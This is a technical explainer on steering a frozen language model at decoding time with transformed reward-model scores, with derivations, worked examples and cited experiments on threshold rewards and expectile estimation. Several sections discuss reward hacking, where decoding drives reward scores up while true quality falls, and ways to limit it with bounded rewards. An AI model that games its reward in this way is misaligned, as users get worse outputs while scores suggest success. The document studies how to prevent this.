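# Steering a fixed language model at decoding time with transformed rewards

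## A fixed language model, a reward model and a decoder

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the decoder picks an end marker. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π_base(y|x) over complete responses y to each prompt x.

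Developers usually make a language model more helpful or less harmful by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Decoding-time steering (also called "inference-time alignment" or "test-time alignment") keeps the weights fixed. A second model scores candidate text, and the decoder uses the scores to favour some candidates over others. An operator can therefore change the scoring for one user or application without changing the language model that everyone else uses, but every response requires extra computation.

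The obvious choice is to give the decoder the score itself. Much recent work instead applies a function to the score first, called a reward transformation, and reports better results. It is not obvious why this would help, because several natural-looking transformations have no effect.

### Scores from comparisons

The scoring model is a reward model, r(x,y), usually trained on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, two responses y₀ and y₁, and a record of which response a person preferred. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y₁ to y₀ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible (*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, 2025). Under this assumption, people are equally likely to choose either response when the rewards are equal. They choose the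 higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

The true reward is what the user actually wants, and r only approximates it. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons of assistant responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model picked the preferred response in 74.58% of validation comparisons. Some of the remaining quarter is presumably disagreement among annotators rather than model error, but the accuracy figure does not show how much.

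### Three decoders, and what "without retraining" means

Best-of-N draws N complete responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) adds a weighted reward for the partial response to the log-probability of each candidate next token. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced controlled decoding, which trains a network to predict the reward of the finished response from a partial one and shifts the next-token probabilities towards tokens with high predicted rewards.

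All three methods are described as working "without retraining", but this applies only to the language model's weights. They still need a trained reward model. Controlled decoding also needs a trained prediction network, which generally has to be retrained for a new reward or transformation because it learns to predict one particular reward. The language model may also have been fine-tuned before it was frozen. Khanov and colleagues, for example, first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B for one epoch on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Decoding can also require a lot of computation. With ten candidate tokens per step, ARGS calls the reward model 1,280 times for a 128-token response.

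### The objective and its solution

A decoder that pursued the reward alone would end up wherever the reward model happens to give its highest scores, fluent or not. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, choose the output distribution π that maximises

E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_base).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the penalty is usually used to keep the output in the region where the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety, since the model might otherwise collapse onto a single high-reward answer. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) starts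 instead from a hard limit on the divergence, and β is then the Lagrange multiplier of that limit. The inverse of β, 1/β, is the reward strength.

The problem has an exact solution. Define

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π_r/π_base) + β log Z. Substitute this for r in the objective, and for any π whatever,

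E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_base) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π_r. So π_r, the tilted distribution, is the unique optimum. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give the full argument in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace the result to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s.

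The most useful form of the solution compares two responses, because Z(x) then drops out:

π_r(y₁|x) / π_r(y₀|x) = [π_base(y₁|x) / π_base(y₀|x)] × exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀))/β).

The tilt multiplies the base model's odds between two responses by a factor that depends on their reward gap. At strength zero the factor is 1, so the base model is unchanged. As the strength goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the highest-reward responses among those the base model can produce. A response with base probability zero stays at zero at any strength, and a very improbable one is unreachable in practice because drawing it would take too many samples. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) states that steering works only if the base model already gives enough probability to high-reward responses.

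The optimum is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^640 responses of 128 tokens. Sampling token by token does not avoid this sum. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the exact probability of even one next token depends on every possible continuation. Practical decoders therefore approximate the tilted distribution, some much more closely than others.

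### A worked example with two responses

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to argue against giving the decoder the learned reward itself. A user asks a political question, and the base model gives a left-leaning response with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user prefers neutrality, so the true reward is 1 for the left-leaning response and 2 for the neutral one. The reward strength is 1, and the reward model is perfect.

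The tilt gives the left-leaning response a weight of 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and the neutral one a weight of 0.1 × e² = 0.74. After normalising, the neutral response has probability 0.23. The user's expected true reward is 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 2 = 1.23, against 1.10 with no steering. Even with a perfect reward model and an exact optimiser, the user gets the unwanted response about three times out of four.

If the decoder uses rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.01, and the probability of the neutral response rises to 0.69. The true rewards are still 1 and 2, so the expected true reward rises to 1.69, but the last row of this table shows another way to get this improvement.

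| Rewards given to the decoder | Reward strength 1/β | Probability of the neutral response | Expected true reward | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.00 |

Tripling the reward strength while leaving the rewards unchanged gives exactly the same distribution as the reshaped reward, because the odds depend on the rewards only through the reward gap divided by β, which is 3 in both cases. Wang, Lin and colleagues hold the strength at 1 because large values make the text degenerate in practice. But both changes move the output 1.00 nats from the base model, instead of 0.07, so the reshaped reward carries any risk that the tripled strength does.

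An example with one prompt and two responses is too small to show what a transformation adds. A distribution over two responses has a single free number, the odds between them, and increasing the strength can raise the odds of the preferred response to any value. Showing what a transformation adds requires a third response or a second prompt. The method in the same paper does go beyond this example, because its threshold reward has a cut-off that depends on the prompt, which is how the paper distinguishes it from tuning the strength.

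### Which changes to a reward matter

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the tilted distribution. It multiplies every weight and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. For two responses, rewards of 1 and 2 yield the same distribution as rewards of 11 and 12 or of −4 and −3. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* states this result as a lemma, and states in another that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt also predict the same human preferences. Comparison data therefore cannot determine the constant, so training leaves the zero point of the reward scale arbitrary for each prompt.

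Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes only the strength. For example, doubling every reward is the same as halving β. Readers therefore need to know the reward model's scale to interpret a reported strength such as 1.5, and a strength tuned for one reward model does not carry over to another.

Applying a nonlinear function to the rewards changes the shape of the distribution in a way that adjusting β cannot. For three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the plain tilt multiplies the base model's odds by the same factor, exp(1/β), at each step up in reward. If the function changes the rewards to 0, 3 and 3, then at β = 1 the odds of each better response over the worst rise by a factor of about 20, while the odds between the two better responses stay the same as in the base model. No β gives this result with the original rewards, because exp(1/β) would have to equal both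 20 and 1.

A multiplier that varies with the prompt is an intermediate case. It only changes the strength on any single prompt, but it can set different strengths for different prompts, which no single β can do. Suppose there is a second prompt on which the base model gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the reward gap is again 1. Strength 3 fixes the political question, but it also raises the probability of the higher-scoring response on the second prompt to 0.95, compared with 0.73 at strength 1. If the second gap is mostly noise in the reward model, this extra increase has no benefit. A prompt-dependent transformation can apply strength 3 to the political question and a lower strength to the second prompt.

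In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) warn against applying a nonlinear function to rewards whose zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the transformation caps rewards at 5. If one reward model gives two responses 1 and 2, the cap changes nothing. If another gives them 11 and 12, both rewards become 5 and the preference is lost, even though the two models fit the comparison data equally well and would have steered identically without the cap. The remedy is to subtract a reference value for the same prompt, such as the score of a reference response or a quantile of the scores of the base model's own samples. The arbitrary constant shifts the reward and the reference value equally, so it cancels.

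### Reasons to transform

Bias in the base model explains the political example. A reward gap from comparison data reflects how reliably people prefer one response to the other, but not how rarely the base model produces the better one. The rarer that response is, the larger the gap the tilt needs. To raise a response to even odds from 9 to 1 against, the gap divided by β must reach 2.2. From 999 to 1 against, it must reach 6.9. People's preference may be equally firm in both cases, so the same raw reward gap can be large enough on one prompt and far too small on another.

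Errors in the reward model are, by contrast, a reason to shrink reward gaps, at least among responses that are already good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider two responses that people would prefer to a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. They doubt that a learned reward model could reliably detect the difference, which a reader would hardly notice. Yet the two rewards lie 2.3 apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, so at strength 1 the tilt multiplies the odds of the slightly better response relative to the other by 10. The more candidates a decoder searches, the more likely it is that the top score belongs to a response the reward model overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to be an overestimate.

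Together, these two considerations favour a large gap between clearly worse and clearly better responses, and small gaps within each group. A global strength cannot produce this pattern because it scales every gap by the same factor.

Operators also often have several goals, but the decoder accepts only one number. Chittepu and colleagues combine a helpfulness reward r with a harmfulness score c from a separate model, as r − λc, and the difficulty is then in choosing λ. Any plain weighted sum lets a high score on one goal make up for failure on the other. When this is unacceptable, one way to limit it is to apply a nonlinear transformation to each score before adding them.

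### Reward hacking and oversteering

Steering can fail in two ways, which need different checks. In reward hacking, the reward model's score rises while true quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues define it in terms of the parameter that controls how strongly a method steers, such as N in best-of-N. As this parameter increases, so do the expected score and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the parameter, the expected true reward is always lower than at that value. In oversteering, the reward strength is so high that the text degenerates and even the reward model's score falls.

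ARGS has shown both reward hacking and oversteering. Wang, Lin and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and strengths from 0.5 to 2. For 300 of the prompts, GPT-4 compared the steered response with an unsteered one. As the strength increased, the average reward rose, but the share of steered responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered ones fell below 40%. GPT-4's judgement is only a stand-in for the true reward. At strength 0.5 there was no sign of hacking. Khanov and colleagues observed oversteering with an earlier model, where the average reward rose with the weight on the reward up to a point and then declined. They suspect that a heavy weight favours tokens that bring immediate reward at the expense of overall coherence.

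The exact tilted distribution is open to hacking but cannot oversteer. The derivative of its expected reward with respect to the strength, 1/β, is the variance of the reward under the tilt. Variance is never negative, so the reward model's average score cannot fall as the strength grows. Best-of-N has the same property as N grows, because the best of more draws scores at least as high on average. It is still open to hacking, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that its performance degrades at large N when the reward model is imperfect. A reward score that falls at high strength therefore indicates that the decoder has stopped approximating the tilt. Plotting the score against the strength is enough to detect this failure, but detecting hacking requires a judge independent of the reward model, because the score keeps rising.

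## Deriving the best bounded reward for a prompt

A useful transformation widens the gap between worse and better responses without widening every gap by the same factor. Clips, sigmoids and logarithms can all do roughly this. Wang and colleagues instead derive the reward by solving an optimisation problem. The solution takes only two values, 0 and B, and is optimal for a given range of rewards but not for a given KL divergence.

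### The game

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower then makes its best reply. Here the leader is the provider of the reward model, and the follower is the language model with its decoder. The leader knows the user's true reward, written u(x,y) in this section, but does not have to pass it on. The leader may choose any reward r with 0 ≤ r(x,y) ≤ B. The follower responds with the tilted distribution π_r. For each prompt separately, the leader wants to

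maximise E[u(x,y)] over r, with y drawn from π_r and 0 ≤ r(x,y) ≤ B.

The lower limit of 0 does not restrict the leader, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. The constraint limits the range, the difference between the largest and smallest reward. Steering can therefore change the base model's odds between any two responses by at most a factor of k = exp(B/β). Without the cap, the problem would have no solution, since the leader could always gain by widening the gap between the best response and the rest.

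Only the follower's objective includes a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. The claim that using the learned reward u directly is suboptimal depends on this. If the leader's objective included the same penalty, the best reward to give the follower would be u itself, because tilting the base model by u maximises E[u] − β KL.

Economists study similar problems as contract design, where a principal offers payments that depend on the outcome and an agent decides how to act. Wang and colleagues treat the reward provider as the principal, the language model as the agent and B as a limit on payments. However, a principal normally pays from its own money, whereas the reward provider gives up nothing by offering rewards. In *An analytically solvable principal-agent model*, Mattsson and Weibull (2023) analyse an agent who can choose any probability distribution over outcomes, at an effort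 cost related to KL divergence. When the agent is risk neutral, the best contract is a debt contract, in which the agent owes a fixed amount and keeps any surplus. The agent's pay therefore rises gradually above a threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues' reward jumps straight to its maximum.

### Why every reward goes to 0 or B

The leader's best choice is a threshold reward (Theorem 1 in Wang and colleagues' paper), which gives B to responses whose true reward is above a cut-off m(x) and 0 to those below. The cut-off equals the average true reward of the model's responses when it is steered with this threshold reward.

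The proof asks what happens when the leader slightly changes the reward of one response. Fix the prompt and number the responses. Response i has true reward u_i, receives reward r_i from the leader, and has probability π_i under the tilted distribution. Let ū be the current average true reward, the sum of π_i u_i. Differentiating the tilted distribution gives

∂π_i/∂r_i = π_i (1 − π_i)/β, and ∂π_j/∂r_i = −π_i π_j/β for every other response j.

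Raising r_i thus moves probability to response i and takes it from all the others in proportion to what they have. Multiplying each change by the true reward of the response concerned and adding up gives the effect on the average:

∂ū/∂r_i = π_i (u_i − ū)/β.

The factor π_i/β is positive for any response the base model can produce, so the derivative's sign depends only on whether response i is better or worse than the current average. Raising the reward of a better response always helps, so the leader should set it to B, and should set the reward of a worse response to 0. Only a response exactly at the average can have a reward in between, since its reward makes no difference. The cut-off is therefore ū, the average achieved.

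Wang and colleagues reach this conclusion through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which an optimum under inequality constraints has to satisfy. Points that are not optimal can also satisfy these conditions, but a short argument rules this out here. Any reward between 0 and B multiplies the base probability p_i of each response by a weight w_i between 1 and k, before normalisation. The resulting average exceeds m exactly when the sum of p_i w_i (u_i − m) is positive. That sum is largest when w_i is k for every response above m and 1 for every response below m. If m is the average that this threshold reward achieves, the largest possible sum is zero, so no reward within the range can give an average above m.

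The same result appeared earlier in mathematical finance. Delbaen (2013), in *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles*, studies all distributions whose ratio to a base distribution varies by at most a fixed factor. He proves that the extreme points of this set, the ones that are not mixtures of other members, have ratios with only two values. He looks for the lowest average rather than the highest, but reversing the sign of the reward turns one problem into the other. The optimal average is an expectile, a relative of the quantile that takes account of how far outcomes lie from it as well as how many lie on each side. In the notation used here, the cut-off is the m for which

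k × E[amount by which u exceeds m] = E[amount by which u falls short of m],

with both averages taken over the base model's own responses and counting zero for responses on the other side of m.

### Four responses

Suppose the base model can give four responses with true rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its average true reward is 1. Let k = 4, so B = 1.39β.

At the start, the response worth 1 is exactly average, so a small change to its reward has no effect. Raising the rewards of the responses worth 2 and 3 lifts the average above 1, and the response worth 1 is then below average and should get 0. The response worth 2 remains above average throughout. With a reward of B for the two best responses, their weights are 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the other two keep weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The total is 1.9, and the average true reward is

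(0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) / 1.9 = 3.1 / 1.9 = 1.632.

This is also the cut-off, and it lies between 1 and 2 as required. The expectile equation gives the same answer. Base responses exceed 1.632 by 0.2105 on average and fall short of it by 0.842, four times as much.

Giving B to the best response alone yields only 1.462, because that response starts from a probability of 0.1 and a factor of 4 still leaves it below one half. Giving B to the best three yields 1.429. Wang and colleagues give a similar example with five responses, B = 2 and β = 1, in which a smoothed version of the threshold reward gives an average true reward of 1.39, against 1.06 when only the top response gets the bonus. The smoothed reward does better because the top response was rare under the base model, while two others that were nearly as good were much more common.

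How selective the reward should be depends on B/β. In the four-response example, the cut-off rises above 2 when k exceeds 11, so only the best response should get B. As k falls towards 1, the cut-off falls towards the base model's average of 1.

If the original reward is rescaled to run from 0 to B, the four responses get 0, B/3, 2B/3 and B, and the average true reward is 1.508. The threshold reward does better because it gives the response worth 2 the full factor of 4 instead of 2.5, and gives the response worth 1 no reward. By the theorem, it never does worse than the original reward when both fit within the same range. The original reward can do better if it has a wider range. Unscaled at β = 1, its range is 3, k is effectively 20, and the average true reward is 2.084.

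### The same example under a KL limit

If the leader must keep the KL divergence within a limit but can use any range, the best distribution is again the tilt by the original reward, at the strength where the divergence just reaches the limit. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that no other distribution does as well, so a nonlinear transformation cannot improve on it.

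In the example, the threshold reward moves the output 0.234 nats from the base model, while the original reward scaled to the same range moves it 0.120 nats. When the strength on the original reward is increased until the output also moves 0.234 nats, the average true reward is 1.714, higher than the 1.632 from the threshold reward.

| | Base model | Threshold reward | Original reward, same range | Original reward, same KL divergence |
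| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the response worth 0 | 0.400 | 0.211 | 0.225 | 0.168 |
| Probability of the response worth 1 | 0.300 | 0.158 | 0.268 | 0.239 |
| Probability of the response worth 2 | 0.200 | 0.421 | 0.283 | 0.304 |
| Probability of the response worth 3 | 0.100 | 0.211 | 0.225 | 0.289 |
| Average true reward | 1.000 | 1.632 | 1.508 | 1.714 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.234 | 0.120 | 0.234 |
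| Largest change in the odds between two responses | none | 4-fold | 4-fold | 6.9-fold |

The two limits give different answers because they restrict different quantities. Under a range limit, a response's reward can rise to B without penalty but no further, so every response whose reward should be raised at all gets B. The responses worth 2 and 3 end up with the same factor. Under a KL limit, each further increase in a response's probability adds more to the KL divergence than the last, since the marginal increase in divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability's ratio to the base probability. The optimum balances this penalty against the true reward, so the logarithm of the ratio rises linearly with the reward. The response worth 3 gets a larger factor than the response worth 2, and its odds against the worst response grow 6.9-fold, which is more than the range limit allows.

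Yang and colleagues also prove that a method which nearly matches the best average reward for its KL divergence must produce nearly the same distribution as the KL-optimal method. In this example, the threshold reward falls 0.08 short of the best average and its output distribution lies 0.053 nats from the KL-optimal one, so the choice between the two limits makes only a modest difference. With only two responses it makes no difference, because any reward then takes at most two values.

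A paper that reports a gain from a threshold reward therefore needs to state what the comparison held fixed. A theorem guarantees the gain when the two rewards have equal range. If the comparison is instead at equal KL divergence, the original reward is at least as good when the reward model is accurate and sampling is exact, so any measured gain must come from an inaccurate reward model or inexact sampling.

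### When a cap on range is the better limit

A range cap keeps the steered probability of every response between 1/k and k times its base probability. A KL limit restricts only an average, so it allows a very large change to a response that the base model almost never produces.

Suppose the base model produces a garbled response once in a million draws, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000 while ordinary scores lie near 0. A distribution that returns the garbled response 1% of the time has an average score of about 10 and a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, which a tight KL limit would permit. Under a range cap with k = 4, the garbled response could have a probability of at most four in a million.

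Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A score is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. If the score is heavy-tailed over the base model's responses, some distribution has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base model as small as one likes. Raising the probability of scores above a very high level t to about c/t, for a fixed c, adds about c to the average, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. When the extreme scores come from error, true quality need not improve. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure.

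The cap provides the protection, not the two-level shape. Sampling under a threshold reward is equivalent to sampling some of the time from the base model and the rest of the time from the base model restricted to responses above the cut-off. In the four-response example, the shares are 53% and 47%. As k grows, samples from the restricted model come to dominate and the cut-off rises. Kwa and colleagues study this kind of selection. When the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of responses scoring above a cut-off falls back to the base model's average as the cut-off rises. A threshold reward with a very large B would have the same weakness.

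The limited evidence available suggests that real reward models tend not to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, which means light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Returning the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They prove that a KL penalty is enough when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, but doubt that the independence holds in practice. They tested only two reward models, neither recent, so their result is weak evidence about the reward models operators use now.

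A range cap also limits harm that the reward model does not measure. *when to use quantilization* discusses the quantilizer, a related method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. No action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/q, so the average unmeasured harm can't either. Among all strategies with the same limit on growth, the quantilizer achieves the highest measured reward. It is also a threshold rule, but it gives actions below the threshold zero probability. It can therefore eliminate an unmeasured benefit of low-scoring responses. A range cap prevents this because every response keeps at least 1/k of its base probability.

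The same reasoning bounds the reward model's average error. In the four-response example, steering raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 4/1.9 = 2.1. If the reward model is off by 0.1 on average over the base model's responses, it is therefore off by at most 0.21 on average over the steered ones. An operator with a trustworthy independent judge can estimate the average error on the base model's responses before steering.

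The cap also limits KL divergence. A simple bound is B/β, which is 1.39 nats for k = 4, but the true maximum is much lower. By Delbaen's result, the extreme cases have two levels, and trying every split between them gives at most 0.234 nats on any prompt. The example nearly reaches this maximum. For token-level decoders, Wang and colleagues' bound grows with response length.

The cap limits how much more likely a rare response can become, whether the response is good or bad. If the only acceptable response has odds of 999 to 1 against it, reaching even odds requires k = 999, and a badly overrated response could then also become hundreds of times more likely. A range cap suits an operator who distrusts high scores and whose base model already produces acceptable responses fairly often. A KL limit makes better use of the scores if the reward model ranks good responses reliably and the main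 worry is general drift from the base model.

### The authors' evidence for the cap

Wang and colleagues justify the cap partly by the KL bound and partly by earlier work on training with human feedback, in which Fu and colleagues (2025) found that bounded rewards reduce reward hacking. To test the cap at decoding time, they repeated the ARGS experiment in which GPT-4's approval fell as the strength rose, but clipped the reward for each candidate token at either 5 or 2. Clipping lowered the reward model's average score, but at the higher strengths GPT-4 rated more of the responses at least as good as unsteered ones. With the clip at 2, they saw no reward hacking even at the highest strength.

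This supports limiting high rewards, but it does not test the theorem's constraint, because clipping from above leaves very low rewards unchanged and the range unbounded. Clipping also weakens the steering wherever scores exceed the threshold, and the weaker steering alone may explain part of the improvement. Comparing clipped and unclipped rewards at equal KL divergence would separate the two effects.

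The cap is meant to limit reward hacking, but the game assumes that the leader knows the true reward and so has no reason to fear it. Because the game leaves out the error that the cap addresses, the theorem can give the best reward for a chosen B but no guidance on which B to choose.

### More than a change of strength

Wang and colleagues argue that the method does more than turn up the reward strength, because the cut-off depends on the prompt through the base model's distribution over responses. Suppose a second prompt has the same four true rewards but the base probabilities reversed, so that the best response has probability 0.4 and the worst 0.1. With k = 4, the cut-off is now 2.545. A response worth 2 gets B on the first prompt, where it is better than what the steered model otherwise achieves, and 0 on the second, where it is worse. No single strength applied to the original reward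 can do that. Even on the first prompt alone, no strength can reproduce the threshold reward, because it is a nonlinear function of the original one.

The reply is correct that this is a different method, but a cut-off that adapts to the prompt is not automatically an advantage. If the operator wants to limit the KL divergence averaged over prompts, the best policy uses the original reward at the same strength on every prompt, because a single limit sets a single rate of trade-off between reward and divergence. With the two prompts weighted equally, the threshold reward gives an average true reward of 2.09 at an average divergence of 0.227 nats. The original reward, with each unit multiplying the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, gives 2.16 at 0.222 nats. The argument for adapting to the prompt must therefore depend on the range cap, or on learned scores whose scale means different things on different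 prompts.

### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues' proof assumes a finite set of responses, which holds whenever the vocabulary is finite and responses have a maximum length. The argument with weights between 1 and k also works for infinite sets, provided the averages exist.

The assumption that the reward model equals the user's true reward matters much more. In practice the leader has only the learned reward and uses it in place of u. The theorem then identifies the reward within the range that maximises the average learned score, and the cut-off also becomes the average learned score. Any guarantee about true quality needs a further argument about the reward model's errors, such as the bound on their growth given above.

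Theorem 1 also assumes that the follower samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Practical decoders do not, which can remove the threshold reward's advantage. In the four-response example, a decoder that always returned the most probable response under the tilt would return the response worth 2 whether it used the threshold reward, the original reward scaled to the same range, or the original reward at the same KL divergence. Wang and colleagues use greedy decoding in their main experiments, choosing the highest-scoring token at each step, so Theorem 1 motivates the reward they use there but does not predict the gains they measure.

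## Estimating the threshold from samples and smoothing the reward

The best cut-off equals the average reward that the steered model achieves, and that average depends on the cut-off. Computing either exactly would require summing over every possible response. Stackelberg Reward Shaping (SRS), the method of Wang and colleagues, estimates the cut-off from a few responses drawn from the base model and replaces the jump from 0 to B with a smooth curve. Below, r is the learned reward.

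### The procedure

For each prompt, SRS takes five steps.

1. Draw M responses from the base model. Wang and colleagues use M = 10.
2. Score them with the reward model, which gives r₁, …, r_M.
3. Form the helper function F(m), the average over the samples of w_i(m) × (r_i − m). The weight w_i(m) is k = exp(B/β) if r_i is at least m, and 1 otherwise.
4. Find the value m̂ at which F(m̂) = 0, by bisection.
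5. Replace each reward r with B × σ(α(r − m̂)), where σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model and α sets the sharpness of the transition.

In controlled decoding, these steps happen offline, on the data that trains the prediction network, so they add nothing to response time. ARGS repeats them at every token. Its samples are the ten most probable next tokens rather than random draws, so the helper function also weights each one by its base probability. Finding the root adds about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response that takes ARGS about 14 seconds.

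### Why bisection finds the cut-off

The weights 1 and k are the factors by which a threshold reward tilts the base model. F(m) is therefore a positive number times the difference between the average reward that a cut-off of m would produce and m itself. F(m) is positive if m is below that average, negative if m is above it, and zero if the two are equal.

Theorem 2 in Wang and colleagues' paper states that F is continuous and strictly decreasing, and that its only root is the optimal cut-off. With averages over the base model's responses, F can be written as

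F(m) = (E[r] − m) + (k − 1) × E[amount by which r exceeds m].

The first term falls by 1 whenever m rises by 1, and the second never rises. The expression also has no jumps, because a response's weight drops from k to 1 as m passes its reward r, where r − m is zero.

F cannot be negative at the lowest sampled reward or positive at the highest, so bisection starts from the interval between them. It evaluates F at the midpoint, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats.

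Suppose ten responses score 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5.5, with an average of 2.8, and let k = 2. The first midpoint is 3.25, where F = −0.125, so the root is lower. The next is 2.125, where F = 1.55, so the root is between the two. Thirteen halvings narrow the interval to less than 0.001 around 3.154. Three responses score above this, and giving them double weight produces the same number as an average:

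(15 + 2 × 13) / (7 + 2 × 3) = 41/13 = 3.154.

Here 15 is the sum of the seven lower scores and 13 the sum of the three higher ones.

With a finite sample, bisection is unnecessary because *Expectile Asymptotics* (Holzmann and Klar, 2015) gives an exact formula that needs only the sorted scores. For each possible split, the formula takes a weighted average in which the higher scores have weight k. The cut-off is the average that falls between the two scores on either side of its split. It is also the largest of these averages, because no reward within the range does better than the optimal threshold. In the example, giving double weight to the top two, three or four scores produces averages of 3.125, 3.154 and 3.143, so the cut-off is 3.154.

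### An expectile, and the samples it needs

Setting F to zero and rearranging gives the expectile equation from the previous section. Holzmann and Klar define the expectile at level τ as the number that minimises the average squared error when values above it have weight τ and values below it have weight 1 − τ. The expectile at τ = 1/2 is the mean. For SRS, the weight above must be k times the weight below, so τ = k/(1 + k), which is 2/3 when k = 2.

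This connection supplies an error analysis that Wang and colleagues' paper lacks. They note that the sample version of F is an unbiased estimate of the true F, but its root can still be biased, and they give no rate at which the error shrinks as M grows. Holzmann and Klar prove that the sample expectile converges to the true one whenever the mean is finite. If the variance is also finite, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and they give its approximate distribution, which is normal unless some responses score exactly at the cut-off. For the ten scores with k = 2, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.46, compared with 0.39 for the sample mean. Reducing the expectile's standard error to 0.1 would take about 210 samples.

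A single extreme score can also move an expectile far. If the reward model overrated the best response by scoring it 10 instead of 5.5, the cut-off would rise from 3.154 to 3.875, and the response scoring 3.5 would drop below it. A quantile such as the median would not move.

Large values of k make estimation much harder. For the ten scores, Wang and colleagues' settings for controlled decoding give a bound of 6.75 and a reward strength of 1.5, so k = exp(10.1), or about 25,000. The estimated cut-off is then 5.499, just under the highest score, and only one response passes, as is the case for any k above 9. If the base model's rewards were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation as the sample, the true cut-off would be about 6.9, which only about one response in 2,000 would exceed. Ten samples are unlikely to locate it, because the estimate cannot exceed the highest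 score in the sample.

Two general results also give weaker guarantees as k grows. Delbaen proves that the error in an expectile estimated from samples is at most k times the average amount by which rewards would have to move to turn the sample's distribution into the true one. *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) derives a sample size that guarantees a given precision. For light-tailed distributions, this sample size grows with k², so going from k = 2 to k = 25,000 multiplies it by more than 150 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer samples may be enough in practice.

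Wang and colleagues' test of the sample size M provides little evidence about estimation error, because in ARGS M is also the number of tokens the decoder can choose from. On HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B, increasing M from 10 to 20 raised the average reward of ARGS with SRS from 3.33 to 3.40, while that of plain ARGS fell from 3.23 to 3.20. Wang and colleagues suggest that a more accurate cut-off may explain the gain, but the larger M also gave the decoder ten more options at every step. The added tokens are less probable and have little weight in the helper function, so the cut-off probably moved little.

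### Smoothing the threshold

A hard threshold at 3.154 would assign no reward to a response scoring 3.15 and the full B to one scoring 3.16, even though the standard error of the cut-off is 0.46. It would also treat responses scoring 3.5 and 5.5 as equally good. The sigmoid removes the jump and keeps some difference between responses on the same side of the cut-off. A response exactly at the cut-off gets B/2, and near it the new reward rises by about Bα/4 for each unit of the old one. α multiplies a difference in scores, so its effect depends on the reward model's scale, and a value tuned for one reward model may not suit another.

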